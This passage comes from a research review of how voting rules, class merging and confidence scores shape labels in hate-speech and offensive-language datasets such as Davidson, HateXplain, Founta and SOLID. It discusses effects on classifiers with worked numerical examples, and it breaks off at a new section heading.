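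When opinion is nearly even, each extra vote helps only a little. If 60% of people would flag a post, a majority vote among three annotators labels it offensive 65% of the time, and a majority vote among nine does so 73% of the time. Extra votes matter much less for clear cases. *Online hate ratings vary by extremes*, an analysis of 5,665 ratings on 1,133 comments, found that people agreed most on the least hateful comments and least on moderately hateful ones. This suggests that comments at the extremes need fewer annotators. A project with a fixed budget could collect a few votes on every post, then more on posts where those votes split.

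Three votes on a two-way question always produce a majority, because at least two must match. Salminen, Kamel and colleagues (2021), in *The Problem of Majority Voting in Crowdsourcing with Binary Classes*, warn that this guaranteed majority can make labels look more certain than they are. In their set of 3,000 crowd labels for online hate, three annotators agreed fully on 28.4% of comments. The other 71.6% were decided by two votes to one. With nine annotators, full agreement fell to 19.5%, and with ten, 4.11% of comments ended in a tie.

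Some of that fall is unavoidable, since extra votes can only break unanimity. But the fall is unusually small. If nine people are unanimous on 19.5% of comments, three of them picked at random should be unanimous on at least 33%, because even when the nine split five to four, three random votes match a sixth of the time. The three votes behind the 28.4% must therefore have differed more often than three randomly picked votes would. Salminen and colleagues recommend first having at least five people label a small sample, to check how stable the agreement is. A project could then see whether its two-to-one labels tend to stay the same when more people vote.

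### Weighting annotators by reliability

The rules so far count every vote equally, but another approach gives more influence to annotators who appear more reliable. The best-known method comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979) developed it in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* to estimate how often each observer made errors in patient records when nobody knew the true answer. The method alternates between estimating the answers and estimating the errors.

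Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla judge the same 100 posts. All three flag 10 of them. Carla alone flags another 20, which mock a regional accent, and nobody flags the remaining 70.

1. **Guess the labels.** Use the vote shares as initial probabilities. The ten posts that everyone flagged start at 1, the accent posts at 1/3 and the rest at 0. The estimated number of offensive posts is 10 + 20/3 = 16.7, a prevalence of 16.7%.
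2. **Estimate each annotator's error rates.** Ana and Ben each flagged ten of the estimated 16.7 offensive posts, so they appear to miss 40%. Carla appears to miss none. But 13.3 of her flags fall on the estimated 83.3 inoffensive posts, a false-alarm rate of 16%.
3. **Reweight the votes.** For each accent post, multiply the prevalence of each class by the probability of the three votes in that class. This gives 0.167 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.027 for offensive and 0.833 × 1 × 1 × 0.16 = 0.133 for not offensive. The new probability of offensive is 0.027 / (0.027 + 0.133), or about 17%.
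4. **Repeat with the new labels.** The probability drops to 5% in the second round and 0.4% in the third. Carla's estimated false-alarm rate approaches 22%.

The general formula for the third step is

P(class c | votes) ∝ π(c) × Π θⱼ(vⱼ | c),

where π(c) is the prevalence of class c, vⱼ is annotator j's vote, and θⱼ(vⱼ | c) is the estimated probability that this annotator casts that vote when the true class is c. The product runs over everyone who judged the post.

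The calculation treats Carla the same way whether she is careless or comes from the region and recognises the posts as insults. The method assumes that each post has one true label, so it treats a consistent minority view as a consistent error. A majority vote would also have labelled the accent posts inoffensive, but it would have left a record of two votes to one. This method instead makes the label nearly certain and gives Carla's flags less weight on every other post she judges.

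This matters most when different people judge different posts. Two people who share Carla's view will sometimes outnumber the third annotator. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives an example of how weighting votes by reliability can overturn a two-to-one majority. The example has two classes, which can stand for "offensive" and "not offensive", and 20% of items belong to the first. Two annotators vote "offensive" and one votes "not offensive".

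The first annotator flags 75% of offensive posts and 40% of inoffensive ones, so this annotator's flag multiplies the odds of "offensive" by 0.75/0.40 = 1.9. The second flags 65% and 30%, for a factor of 2.2. The third flags 90% and 20%, so this annotator's "not offensive" vote multiplies the odds by 0.1/0.8 = 0.125. Starting from odds of one to four, the three votes give an 11% probability that the post is offensive. If the error rates describe real mistakes, this estimate is better than the majority label. If they describe a stricter view of what is offensive, the calculation has overruled that view on a post where most of the annotators held it.

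The method has advantages over removing people. Passonneau and Carpenter point out that it gives no weight to someone who clicks at random but can still get useful information from someone with a predictable bias. Even a person who always gives the wrong answer is informative, because the model can reverse their votes. But if too many people do this, the model cannot determine which group is right. People who share an opinion cause a related problem, because the formula multiplies their votes as though each were independent evidence about the true label.

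Pandya and colleagues took 100 disputed posts from each of two sexism datasets and had an expert decide whether the minority label was defensible. The expert found it defensible in 69% of cases in one dataset and 76% in the other, which suggests that treating all dissent as error would discard many reasonable judgments. However, the test was lenient, because a label passed if someone could explain it, even if the annotator had chosen it by accident.

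For abusive tweets, weighting votes by annotator reliability has made little practical difference. Shin and Schoenauer Sebag trained BERT on about 380,000 tweets with 1.9 million votes, typically five per tweet. The area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision at every level of recall, was 0.6861 with Dawid and Skene's method and 0.6854 with majority labels. The difference was not significant across repeated training runs. Two other weighting methods, Snorkel and FlyingSquid, scored 0.6750 and 0.6597. The researchers suggest that errors in estimating each annotator's accuracy may cancel out the benefit of weighting. They also had so much data that leaving out a fifth barely changed the result for majority labels, so weighting may help more in small datasets.

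The test favoured majority voting because the researchers also used majority votes to label the test tweets, so a method that corrected the majority would lose points. The result therefore shows that weighting does not predict majority labels better, but it cannot show which labels are more accurate. Leaving out the annotators who had judged the fewest tweets was simpler and helped every method. Keeping the 200 most active of the 248 annotators removed almost no data.

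### Classifiers trained under different rules

Researchers can measure a voting rule's effect on a classifier by training the same model several times on the same posts and changing only the labels. Pandya and colleagues did this with BERT and a related model, RoBERTa. They compared majority labels with "minority" labels, meaning the label that the fewest annotators chose. If one annotator out of five calls a post sexist, the minority rule and the one-vote rule both label it sexist. But if four of the five call it sexist, the minority rule labels it not sexist, while the one-vote rule still labels it sexist. With two classes, the minority rule reverses the majority's decision on every disputed post.

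In a set of about 5,700 tweets with five votes each, this reversal changed 34% of the labels. About 18% of all tweets switched to sexist and 16% switched away from it, so the share of sexist tweets rose only from 31.5% to 34.3%. These figures imply that an ordinary one-vote rule would have labelled about 50% of the tweets sexist, and an ordinary unanimity rule 16%.

The classifiers' predictions differed much more than the overall label shares did. RoBERTa labelled 28.3% of tweets sexist when trained on majority labels and 48.6% when trained on minority labels. For BERT, the gap was 10 or 12 percentage points, depending on which of two conflicting published figures is correct. In EDOS, the label shares differed by 3.5 percentage points and BERT's predictions by 7.6.

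| Share labelled sexist | Majority labels | Minority labels | Expert labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets: training data | 31.5% | 34.3% | – |
| Tweets: RoBERTa's predictions | 28.3% | 48.6% | – |
| EDOS: training data | 24.4% | 27.9% | 24.3% |
| EDOS: BERT's predictions | 22.6% | 30.2% | 25.4% |
| EDOS: RoBERTa's predictions | 19.5% | 25.0% | 19.2% |

Pandya and colleagues conclude that training amplifies the bias of a voting rule. Another explanation is that the minority labels were hard to learn, because they put tweets that four out of five people called sexist in the same class as tweets that nobody did. RoBERTa's average F1 across the two classes fell from 0.84 to 0.68, and a classifier that separates the classes poorly may overpredict the smaller one. The experiment shows that labels with similar prevalence can produce very different classifiers, but not how a classifier would behave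 under the one-vote rule.

Dehghan and colleagues tested voting rules closer to those that dataset builders use. They had three annotators label each of 11,021 Turkish tweets about topics such as refugees, Greece and LGBTQ people, and trained a Turkish version of BERT on 80% of the data. Some training sets contained only tweets on which all the annotators agreed, some added those with a clear majority, and some included every tweet, with ties broken. One test set contained only tweets with unanimous labels, and a broader one added those with a clear majority. The scores below are the average F1 of the two classes when the model chooses between hate speech and no hate speech.

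| Training tweets | Unanimous test tweets | Broader test set |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous only | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Clear majority | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| All, with ties counted as hate speech | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| All, with ties counted as no hate speech | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| All, with ties broken at random | 0.84 | 0.81 |

About 10% of the tweets were tied, even though three annotators with one vote each cannot tie between two classes. The ties arose because annotators could tick several kinds of hate speech, and the researchers counted each tick as a separate vote. Someone who ticked both "insult" and "threat" therefore cast two votes for hate speech, enough to tie with two annotators who saw none. The researchers also tried dividing each person's single vote among the boxes they ticked. With ties counted as hate speech, this raised the score on the broader test set only from 0.836 to 0.841.

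Training on unanimous tweets alone had the largest effect, cutting the score on the broader test set by ten points compared with clear-majority training. The tie-breaking rule changed that score by no more than about two points, unsurprisingly, since it affected few tweets. It made a larger difference on unanimous test tweets, where counting ties as no hate speech gave the best result. Dehghan and colleagues take this as evidence that disputed tweets can improve a classifier even on clear cases. But the other two tie-breaking rules did worse on these tweets than training on unanimous tweets alone, so the gain depends on how ties are labelled. Dehghan and colleagues also report only one score per rule, without the variation between training runs, so small differences are hard to interpret.

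A stricter rule can also raise a classifier's score by making the test easier. Assenmacher and colleagues trained a German BERT model on RP-Crowd labels that required two rejections, and again on labels that required three. The probability that the classifier scored a rejected comment above an accepted one was 0.889 under the two-rejection rule and 0.914 under the three-rejection rule. The researchers caution against comparing these scores directly because each classifier was tested on labels made under its own rule. Comments that three people reject are probably easier to recognise than those that only two reject.

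Training on majority labels also does not guarantee that a classifier will predict the majority label. On HateXplain's disputed test posts, the classifier of Muhumuza and colleagues matched the majority label only 58% of the time. It predicted a dissenting annotator's label on another 29% of the posts, and a label that none of the three annotators had chosen on the remaining 13%.

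## Counting hateful posts as offensive

Annotators often choose among more classes than a classifier learns. For example, they may sort posts into hateful, offensive and neutral (neither), while the classifier separates only two classes. To reduce three classes to two, researchers can count hateful posts as offensive, count offensive posts as not hateful, or leave out the offensive posts and compare hateful posts with neutral ones. Leaving out a class also determines which posts the classifier learns to tell apart, although it isn't strictly class merging.

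### How the choice changes the positive class

This decision greatly changes the size of the positive class in the tweets that Davidson and colleagues collected. The team found 33,458 Twitter users who had written words from Hatebase, an online list of terms that internet users had identified as hate speech. From these users' 85.4 million tweets, it drew about 25,000 that contained a listed term. Of the 24,802 tweets that received a label, a majority of annotators labeled 5% hateful, 76% offensive and 16.6% neither hateful nor offensive. The positive class therefore makes up 5% of the labeled tweets if it contains only hateful ones, and about 81% if it also contains offensive ones. Neither figure describes Twitter as a whole, because the researchers picked the tweets by keyword.

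Later studies have used these tweets in all the ways described above. *A Federated Learning Approach to Privacy Preserving Offensive Language Identification* (Zampieri, Premasiri and Ranasinghe, 2024) merged hateful and offensive tweets into "offensive", which made 83% of its training tweets positive. *An Explainable DistilBERT-BiLSTM-Attention Framework for Binary and Multi-Class Hate Speech Detection* (2026) and *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* merge the same two classes but call the result "hate", so a tweet quoting vulgar rap lyrics is labeled as hate speech even if every worker chose "offensive but not hate speech".

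*All You Need is "Love"* (2018) instead put offensive tweets in the "not hate" class, where they made up about 80% of the training examples. Every classifier it tested did worse on this dataset than on the others. One explanation it offers is that offensive tweets resemble hateful ones more than harmless ones do, so a class made mostly of offensive tweets is harder to separate from hate.

Jaf and Barakat (2024), in *Empirical Evaluation of Public Hatespeech Datasets*, discarded posts with ambiguous labels such as "abusive", since these posts might not be hateful. For the Davidson data, they list only 1,430 hateful and 1,430 non-hateful tweets even before the step that equalises class sizes, although more than 4,000 tweets in the original data had a majority for "neither". They also treat offensive posts differently across datasets. In a collection of memes labelled only as offensive or non-offensive,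 they list 303 items under "hate".

Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan (2026) used a more complicated rule in *Self-Train, Then Buy*, a study of how to adapt a classifier to a new dataset. They counted a Davidson tweet as hateful if most workers called it hateful, or if most called it offensive and at least one called it hateful. They dropped the other majority-offensive tweets. Tweets that most workers called offensive rather than hateful make up 69.8% of the resulting hate class.

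The table shows the share of positive posts under each treatment, calculated where necessary from the published counts.

| Treatment of offensive posts | Davidson data | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|
| Merged with hateful posts | 83% | 59% |
| Merged with neutral posts | 5% | 31% |
| Left out | about 25% | 43% |
| Rules used by Shubeli and colleagues | 53% | 41% |

The choice also affects whether abuse of particular groups is included in the positive class. Davidson and colleagues found that workers tended to call racist and homophobic tweets hateful but sexist ones only offensive. Mathew and colleagues report that in HateXplain, the most common targets of hateful posts were Africans, Muslims and Jews, while those of offensive posts were women, Africans and gay people. Counting offensive posts as not hateful therefore puts much of the abuse of women in the negative class. Merging offensive posts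 with hateful ones keeps that abuse in the positive class, along with a lot of ordinary swearing.

### Merging before anyone votes

Founta and colleagues reduced their seven original labels to four before the main vote on 80,000 tweets, mainly by merging "offensive", "abusive" and "aggressive". Workers in the trials had to confirm that they had read the definitions, but some of the definitions were nearly the same. Offensive and abusive language could both be strongly impolite, rude and profane, and differed mainly in whether there had to be a target.

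In the first trial, five workers labelled each of 300 tweets as normal, spam or inappropriate. Those who chose inappropriate could tick several of the five remaining labels. Because 53% of the votes went to normal and 15% to spam, the trial gave little information about the other labels. The researchers therefore ran a second trial on only the 88 tweets that workers had found inappropriate.

They then counted the votes for each label on each tweet and calculated correlations between the counts. A positive correlation between two labels means tweets with many votes for one tend to have many for the other. In the second trial, the strongest correlation was between offensive and abusive, at 0.32 on Pearson's measure and 0.41 on Spearman's, which compares ranks instead of counts. Hateful had no significant correlation with any other label, which is one reason the researchers kept it separate.

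The evidence for including "aggressive" in the merger was mixed. In the second trial, its Pearson correlations with offensive and abusive were only 0.06 and 0.01, though the rank correlations of 0.25 and 0.27 were significant. Founta and colleagues also calculated cosine similarity, which is high when two labels both get many votes on the same tweets, even if their counts do not rise and fall together. By that measure, hateful was closer to abusive (0.62) than aggressive was (0.45), so a team using cosine similarity alone might have merged hateful first. They also had a non-statistical reason to keep hateful separate. Of their definitions, only the one for hateful language named the kinds of groups under attack, such as racial or religious ones.

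The researchers tried each of the three old names for the merged class, got similar results and kept "abusive". They acknowledge that agreement then rose partly because the task was simpler. Two people picking labels at random would agree 25% of the time with four labels and 14% with seven. The new trial also covered all 300 tweets, including many normal and spam tweets, which are easier to agree on than the 88 inappropriate ones. In the final dataset, at least four of the five workers agreed on 55.9% of tweets, down from almost 70% in the trial.

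A merger at this stage is permanent, because nobody can tell from the final votes whether a worker who chose "abusive" would have called the tweet aggressive or only offensive. Davidson et al. and Mathew et al. kept their classes separate during the vote, so later users can still decide whether to merge them.

### Merging before or after counting the votes

Even when the votes record every class, researchers have to decide whether to merge first or count first. Let n, o and h be the numbers of votes for neutral, offensive and hateful. If the classes stay separate during a plurality vote, the post gets one of the two objectionable labels only if

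max(o, h) > n.

Merging hateful and offensive first adds their votes together, so the condition becomes

o + h > n.

Because o + h is at least as large as either o or h, merging first can add posts to the offensive class but cannot remove any. It adds posts where neither o nor h alone exceeds the neutral count, but their sum does.

With three votes, a post is undecided only when each class gets one vote. HateXplain has 919 undecided posts. Counting the votes before merging the hateful and offensive classes excludes these posts, and 11,415 of the remaining 19,229 (59.4%) are offensive. If the classes are merged first, all 919 become offensive by two votes to one, which raises the total to 12,334 out of 20,148 (61.2%).

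The difference is less than two percentage points because few of the posts are undecided, and no post that already had a label switches between neutral and offensive. With more classes or more votes, some labels do flip. Suppose five workers choose among the original labels of Founta and colleagues, and a tweet gets two votes for normal and one each for offensive, abusive and aggressive. A plurality vote labels it normal. Merging the three objectionable classes before the count makes the same tweet offensive by three votes to two. With only the three classes neutral, offensive and hateful, five votes can produce a tie, but a flip takes at least seven, for example three for neutral and two for each of the others.

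Merging offensive with neutral has the opposite effect. A post with one vote for each class then becomes not hateful by two votes to one. Shubeli and colleagues label HateXplain's 919 undecided posts this way, although they leave out posts with an offensive majority. The undecided posts make up about a tenth of their "not hate" class, even though two of the three annotators had called each one hateful or offensive. Different researchers can therefore label the same post offensive, label it not hateful or leave it out.

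### Classifiers trained on merged labels

Many researchers merge classes so they can train a classifier on one dataset and test it on another, which requires shared labels. Zampieri, Premasiri and Ranasinghe reduced the labels in four datasets to offensive and not offensive and trained a separate classifier on each dataset. They used fBERT, a version of BERT already trained on more than 1.4 million offensive tweets. The fourth dataset, HASOC, contains posts from Twitter and Facebook. The table gives the average F1 of the two classes, with the share of offensive test posts in brackets.

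| Training data | Davidson (82%) | OLID (27%) | HASOC (35%) | HateXplain (58%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| OLID | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| HASOC | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| HateXplain | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.80 |

The classifiers averaged 0.84 on test posts from their own dataset and about 0.62 on the other three. So giving the classes the same names did not make the datasets interchangeable. The experiment cannot show how much of the drop comes from the labels, because the datasets also differ in platform, topic and search terms. It also did not include classifiers trained on unmerged classes, so it is not evidence that merging made transfer worse.

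*Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* found an even larger gap on the Davidson tweets. BERT reached an average F1 of 0.92 after training on seven English datasets, including Davidson's, but only 0.49 after training on seven different datasets in English, German and Vietnamese. Adding about 46,000 web texts labelled by a language model raised the score to 0.78. The study warns that merging hate, offence and abuse is a simplification and may inflate recall on datasets whose original positive class was broad.

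Similar sampling can matter as much as similar labels. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021), a review of such experiments, describes a 2019 study in which classifiers trained on either the Founta data or OLID did well on the other dataset. The researchers attributed this to similar search terms. They also held that training data with a larger share of abusive posts, including hateful and offensive ones, transferred better to dissimilar datasets. That would favour a broad positive class, but the review found the studies too inconsistent to say which properties of a dataset help.

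Merging can also leave the classes very unbalanced. *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection* (2026) mapped a dataset with six overlapping labels, including offensive, hateful, disrespectful and fearful, onto OLID's two classes. After the mapping, only 11.8% of the English test posts, 20.4% of the French and 27.3% of the Arabic counted as not offensive. According to the study, this imbalance was the decisive factor in how well classifiers transferred between languages.

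Some scores are easy to misread when one class is much larger than the other. If 83% of posts are offensive, a program that flags everything has a precision of 0.83, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.91 on the offensive class. Its F1 on the other class is 0, so the average is 0.45. If offensive posts are instead counted as not hateful, and 5% of posts are hateful, the same program has an F1 of about 0.10 on the hateful class. An F1 score from a merged dataset therefore means little unless the reader knows how the classes were merged and how the score was averaged. *PersonaHate* (2026), for example, reports that its best classifiers exceeded an F1 of 70% on three of four datasets with different label schemes, and presents this as a sign that its labels match several human standards reasonably well. The match could look better or worse if offensive posts were treated differently.

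The experiment by Shubeli and colleagues suggests that training a classifier on the new dataset can recover much of the loss. They measured how often a classifier scores a hateful post above a non-hateful one, where guessing would give 0.5. They trained BERT on one of three datasets (the Davidson data, HateXplain, and HatEval, which contains tweets about women and immigrants) and tested it on each of the other two. The average over the six pairs was 0.672. It rose to 0.861 when they added posts from the new dataset labeled by the language model LLaMA-3, and to 0.914 with the best combination of these labels and 2,000 human ones. They chose that combination for each pair after seeing the test results, so the last figure is somewhat inflated.

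Shubeli and colleagues' merging rules probably affected these results. When LLaMA was confident about a post, its label contradicted the human one for 7.3% of Davidson tweets and 35.2% of HateXplain posts. In 99% of the HateXplain disagreements, LLaMA labeled a post hateful that the dataset counted as not hateful. The undecided posts probably explain some of these disagreements, but they make up only 6% of the retained HateXplain data. In the Davidson data, the "not hate" class contained only neutral tweets, which made the task easier. The researchers acknowledge that their Davidson results partly measure the detection of offensive language.

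### What a merged class can hide

With a broad class, a classifier can score high overall even if it misses most of the hateful posts. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020), in *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, trained BERT on about 160,000 Wikipedia comments that a majority of ten workers had labelled toxic or normal. Toxic is an umbrella term, and part of the study's question was how merging kinds of abuse into one class affects a classifier. They then tested the classifier on tweets with separate labels for several kinds of abuse. The abusive, hateful and normal tweets came from the Founta data, and the sexist and racist ones from a 2016 collection by Waseem and Hovy.

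| Class | Tweets | Flagged as toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 27,150 | 94% |
| Hateful | 4,965 | 62% |
| Racist | 1,976 | 35% |
| Sexist | 3,430 | 26% |
| Normal | 53,851 | 4% |

The average F1 of the toxic and normal classes was 0.90. Abusive tweets made up 72% of the toxic test tweets, and their high detection rate raised recall for the whole toxic class to about 80%. If each of the four kinds of abuse had counted equally, recall would have been 54%.

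The classifier seems to have relied heavily on swear words. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko sorted the tweets by topic, and one topic consisted almost entirely of profanity. The classifier caught at least 99% of the abusive, hateful, sexist and racist tweets in that topic, but it also flagged 74% of the few normal ones. The merger cannot explain all the misses, because the classifier had learned from Wikipedia discussions, and Waseem and Hovy's definitions covered tweets that were not openly rude, such as those defending xenophobia.

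The researchers also varied the number of normal comments in the training data, from equal to the number of toxic comments to nearly ten times that number. As the normal class grew, the classifier caught fewer hateful, sexist and racist tweets, but the average F1 stayed at about 0.90, so a developer who looked only at that score would have missed the decline. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko recommend evaluating each class separately and weighing the consequences of different errors.

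### Arguments for and against merging

One argument for merging is that hateful posts are often too rare for a classifier to learn well. Davidson and colleagues' classifier wrongly labelled only about 5% of offensive tweets as hateful, but the data contains about 15 times as many offensive tweets as hateful ones. The classifier therefore gave a false hateful label to roughly 940 offensive tweets, while it correctly recognised about 760 hateful ones. If the two classes are merged, none of these 940 counts as an error, so part of the improvement would come from the change in scoring and not from better recognition of hate. Merging helps more when the two kinds of posts share features and the user only needs to separate both from harmless text.

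Merging also removes a distinction on which annotators often disagree. The vote was unanimous for only about 26% of the Davidson tweets with a hateful majority, compared with about 70% of those with an offensive majority and 71% of those with a majority for neither. Some of the hateful labels look like mistakes. Davidson and colleagues mention a tweet that called for a boycott of a sports team because its name was racist. They suspect that workers skimmed such tweets and reacted to single words. If the hateful label is this unreliable, a merged label may be more accurate, but the votes for hateful still contain some information, and a researcher can publish them alongside the merged label.

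A shared binary scheme also lets researchers pool datasets that are too small on their own. *Defining, Understanding, and Detecting Online Toxicity* (Shahi and Majchrzak, 2025) cites work by Fortuna and colleagues showing that combining datasets can improve classifiers. *BengaliSent140* (2026) merges seven Bengali datasets into 68,548 hateful and 71,244 non-hateful texts, far more than most single datasets contain. But one of its sources is a cyberbullying dataset of 43,567 comments, and cyberbullying can target a person without attacking any group. Adding datasets to a pool makes it harder to say what its positive class means.

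The main objection to merging is that the label no longer shows how serious a post is. In HateXplain, 8% of labelled Twitter posts and 50% of labelled Gab posts are hateful, about a sixfold difference. After merging, 34% of the Twitter posts and 80% of the Gab posts are offensive, so the rate on Gab is only a little over twice as high. About three quarters of the merged class on Twitter is offensive but not hateful, while most of it on Gab is hateful. A moderator who wants to review the worst posts first cannot use the merged label to find them. A classifier trained on merged labels may not help either, since it can score a mild insult with a swear word higher than a polite call for deportation.

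The larger class can also dominate both training and testing. About 94% of the merged Davidson class had an offensive majority. A classifier that caught all these tweets, missed every hateful one and made no other mistakes would have an F1 of 0.97. This case is extreme, because many hateful tweets contain the same words as offensive ones. But Davidson and colleagues found that their classifier had the most trouble with hateful tweets that contained no swear words or slurs, and developers using a merged score have little reason to improve performance on them.

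Davidson and colleagues also object to merging on legal and moral grounds. Britain, Canada and France prohibit hate speech, while the First Amendment protects it in the United States. If researchers treat offensive language as hate speech, they wrongly portray many people as hate speakers and fail to distinguish everyday rudeness from serious attacks. The objection is strongest when the merged class is called "hate". Calling it "offensive" avoids accusing people of hate speech, but still hides how serious each post is. Keeping the classes separate does not settle legal questions, because the crowd workers applied the researchers' definition, which includes insults to members of a group and is broader than a ban on incitement.

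Some purposes need only the merged class. Mathew and colleagues argue that hateful and offensive posts should be separate classes, and they trained their classifiers that way. But they merged the two into "toxic" to test whether classifiers treat posts that mention particular communities unfairly. One of their measures checks whether toxic posts that do not mention a community get higher scores than normal posts that do. That comparison does not depend on whether a toxic post is hateful or only offensive.

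Annotators can also label posts at several levels, so that users of the dataset can choose how much detail to keep. In OLID, they first decided whether a tweet was offensive, then whether it had a target, and finally whether the target was an individual, a group or something else. Someone who needs two classes can use the first answer, and someone looking for hate speech can start with the offensive tweets aimed at groups, though not every insult to a group is hateful. A developer can also train a classifier on the broad offensive class and still check how many of the attacks on groups it finds.

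## Confidence scores and leaving disputed posts out

Some labels rest on closer votes than others, whatever voting rule and classes a dataset builder chooses. Many datasets therefore include a number for each label, usually called its confidence, and builders often leave out posts with low confidence before training. But researchers use "confidence" for three different quantities.

| Number | Calculated from | What a value of 1 means |
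|---|---|---|
| Vote share | Annotators' votes | Everyone who judged the post chose the label |
| Trust-weighted confidence | Votes and each annotator's accuracy on test questions | Everyone who judged the post chose the label |
| Average classifier score | The outputs of several trained classifiers | Every classifier gave the post the highest possible score |

The vote share is the easiest score to interpret, but it cannot separate careless votes from the other causes of disagreement identified in *Why Don't You Do It Right?* (Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues, 2023). It also doesn't show how many people voted. Three votes out of three and 50 out of 50 both give a share of 1, but the 50 votes are much better evidence that the public agrees.

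### Votes weighted by trust

CrowdFlower, the platform whose workers labelled the Davidson tweets, later became Figure Eight and now belongs to the data company Appen. Appen's *How to Calculate a Confidence Score* gives this formula for the confidence of an answer r:

confidence(r) = (sum of trust scores of annotators who chose r) / (sum of trust scores of all annotators who answered).

By default, the platform labels a multiple-choice question with the answer that has the highest confidence. In Appen's example, eight people choose between beef, chicken and vegetables. The trust scores add up to 4.4703 for beef, 1.8571 for chicken and 0.9231 for vegetables, so the confidence of "beef" is 4.4703 / 7.2505 = 0.617. Because no trust score can exceed 1, five people must have chosen beef, two chicken and one vegetables. The plain vote share for beef is 5/8 = 0.625, so the weighting made almost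 no difference.

Weighting votes by trust usually makes little difference because the trust scores are similar. Appen's *Guide to: Reports Page and Options Page* defines trust as an annotator's accuracy, which the platform measures with test questions. Appen's *Quality Management* explains that the platform removes anyone whose accuracy falls below a minimum and replaces their votes. If the minimum is 0.7, all trust scores lie between 0.7 and 1, so two people with the lowest allowed trust outweigh one person with a perfect score by 1.4 to 1, and three outweigh two by 2.1 to 2. With an odd number of annotators and two classes, the weighting needs at least seven votes to overturn a majority, because three perfect scores can then outweigh four minimal ones by 3 to 2.8. Dawid and Skene's method, by contrast, can overturn a majority of two to one.

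Trust also depends on the project owner, who orders the labels and writes the correct answers to the test questions. If those answers mark reclaimed slurs as offensive, annotators who disagree lose trust or leave the project, and confidence in the "offensive" label rises even though nobody has changed their mind. A high score therefore shows agreement among people who mostly share the project owner's view on the test questions.

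When annotators mark words in a text, Appen uses a different formula under the same name, dividing by the number of annotators instead of their total trust. In its example, three people with trust scores of 0.95, 0.92 and 0.82 mark "Apple" as a brand, and a fourth with 0.91 marks it as a fruit. The confidence of "brand" is 2.69 / 4 = 0.67, while the ordinary formula would give 2.69 / 3.60 = 0.75. A cut-off of 0.7 would therefore keep the label only under the ordinary formula. Even if all four people had chosen "brand", the word-marking formula would give a confidence of only 0.90.

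### Scores averaged over several classifiers

In some datasets, confidence scores come from classifiers instead of votes. For *SOLID*, Rosenthal, Atanasova and colleagues (2020) collected more than nine million English tweets by searching for very common words such as "the" and "of". The team scored the training tweets, which nobody judged by hand, with four classifiers trained on OLID: BERT, two smaller neural networks called LSTM and FastText, and PMI, which relies on how often words and phrases occur in each class. For each tweet, the team published the average of the four scores and their standard deviation, which measures how much the classifiers differed.

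A harmless joke about somebody becoming a pelican scored 0.659 with BERT, 0.304 with the LSTM, 0.568 with FastText and 0.523 with PMI. The average is 0.514, so a cut-off of 0.5 would label the joke offensive. *XD at SemEval-2020 Task 12* (2020) lists another SOLID entry, "a combination of innocence and corruption", with an average of 0.691.

The rule for combining classifier scores matters as much as the voting rule for human annotators. Rosenthal and colleagues count 1,448,861 of the training tweets as offensive, or 15.9%, although they write that less than 3% of randomly selected tweets are offensive. They required all four classifiers to flag a tweet before giving it a further label showing whether the offence had a target. Only 188,974 tweets, or 2.1%, received that label.

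For their own experiments, the researchers kept only tweets with an average below 0.20 or above 0.70. This filter removes the pelican joke and the phrase about innocence, but also a friendly tweet about enjoying a book, which scored 0.215. Adding the remaining tweets to OLID raised FastText's average F1 on OLID's test tweets from 0.662 to 0.720, while BERT's fell from 0.816 to 0.809.

The researchers then checked some of the classifiers' decisions by hand. Of the tweets that the classifiers flagged with high scores, 8% were not offensive. For flags with lower scores, the error rate was 20% based on the published counts, though the text gives 25%. Of 278 tweets that the classifiers only narrowly classified as harmless, 52% were offensive. The scores therefore indicate how reliable a label is.

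But much of that information may come from swear words. On the tweets with clear scores, a list of 22 swear words reached an F1 of 0.936, compared with 0.983 for BERT. On the harder tweets, the list scored 0.580 and BERT 0.570. The researchers also included 2,500 tweets with clearly low scores as non-offensive without checking them by hand, which probably inflates the results on easy tweets.

### Classifiers that agree more than people do

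In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021) compared agreement among classifiers with agreement among people. They collected 400,000 tweets about Covid-19, the 2020 US election and Black Lives Matter. They trained five versions of BERT on slightly different mixes of tweets from the Founta data, counting both abusive and hateful tweets as offensive. All five gave the same label to about 92% of the 400,000 tweets.

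To get enough difficult cases, the team selected similar numbers of tweets on which the five classifiers had split 5–0, 4–1 and 3–2. Most of the classifiers had labelled the tweet offensive in half of the cases. Five American crowd workers then judged each tweet. The team hid a test tweet in every group of five tweets and removed workers who got fewer than 70% of the test tweets right, which left 10,753 tweets with five votes each.

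The correlation between the classifiers' agreement and the workers' was moderate, at 0.51. When all five classifiers labeled a tweet harmless, a majority of workers agreed 96% of the time. When all five labeled it offensive, a majority agreed only 69% of the time, and in 144 of these 2,097 tweets no worker found anything offensive. The classifiers had learned from nearly the same examples, so they tended to make the same mistakes. The four models behind SOLID differ more in design, but they also learned from a single set of labels.

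### Confidence and severity

None of these numbers measures how bad a post is. All five people may call a mild insult offensive because it contains a swear word, while a veiled threat gets only three votes because two people miss the allusion.

A vote share can still rise with severity. If people agree on what a post means but have different thresholds for offence, a worse post crosses more of those thresholds. But the share can't go above 1, so all posts that everyone finds offensive get the same share, even if some are much worse than others.

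Asking about severity separately avoids this problem. Dehghan and colleagues had annotators choose a category for each Turkish tweet and rate the strength of its hate speech from 0 to 10. The average was 4.6 for discriminatory statements and 6.3 for threats, but the ratings within each category of hate speech covered the whole scale. So even a confident category label is a poor guide to how strongly people react to a particular tweet.

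### Moving the cut-off

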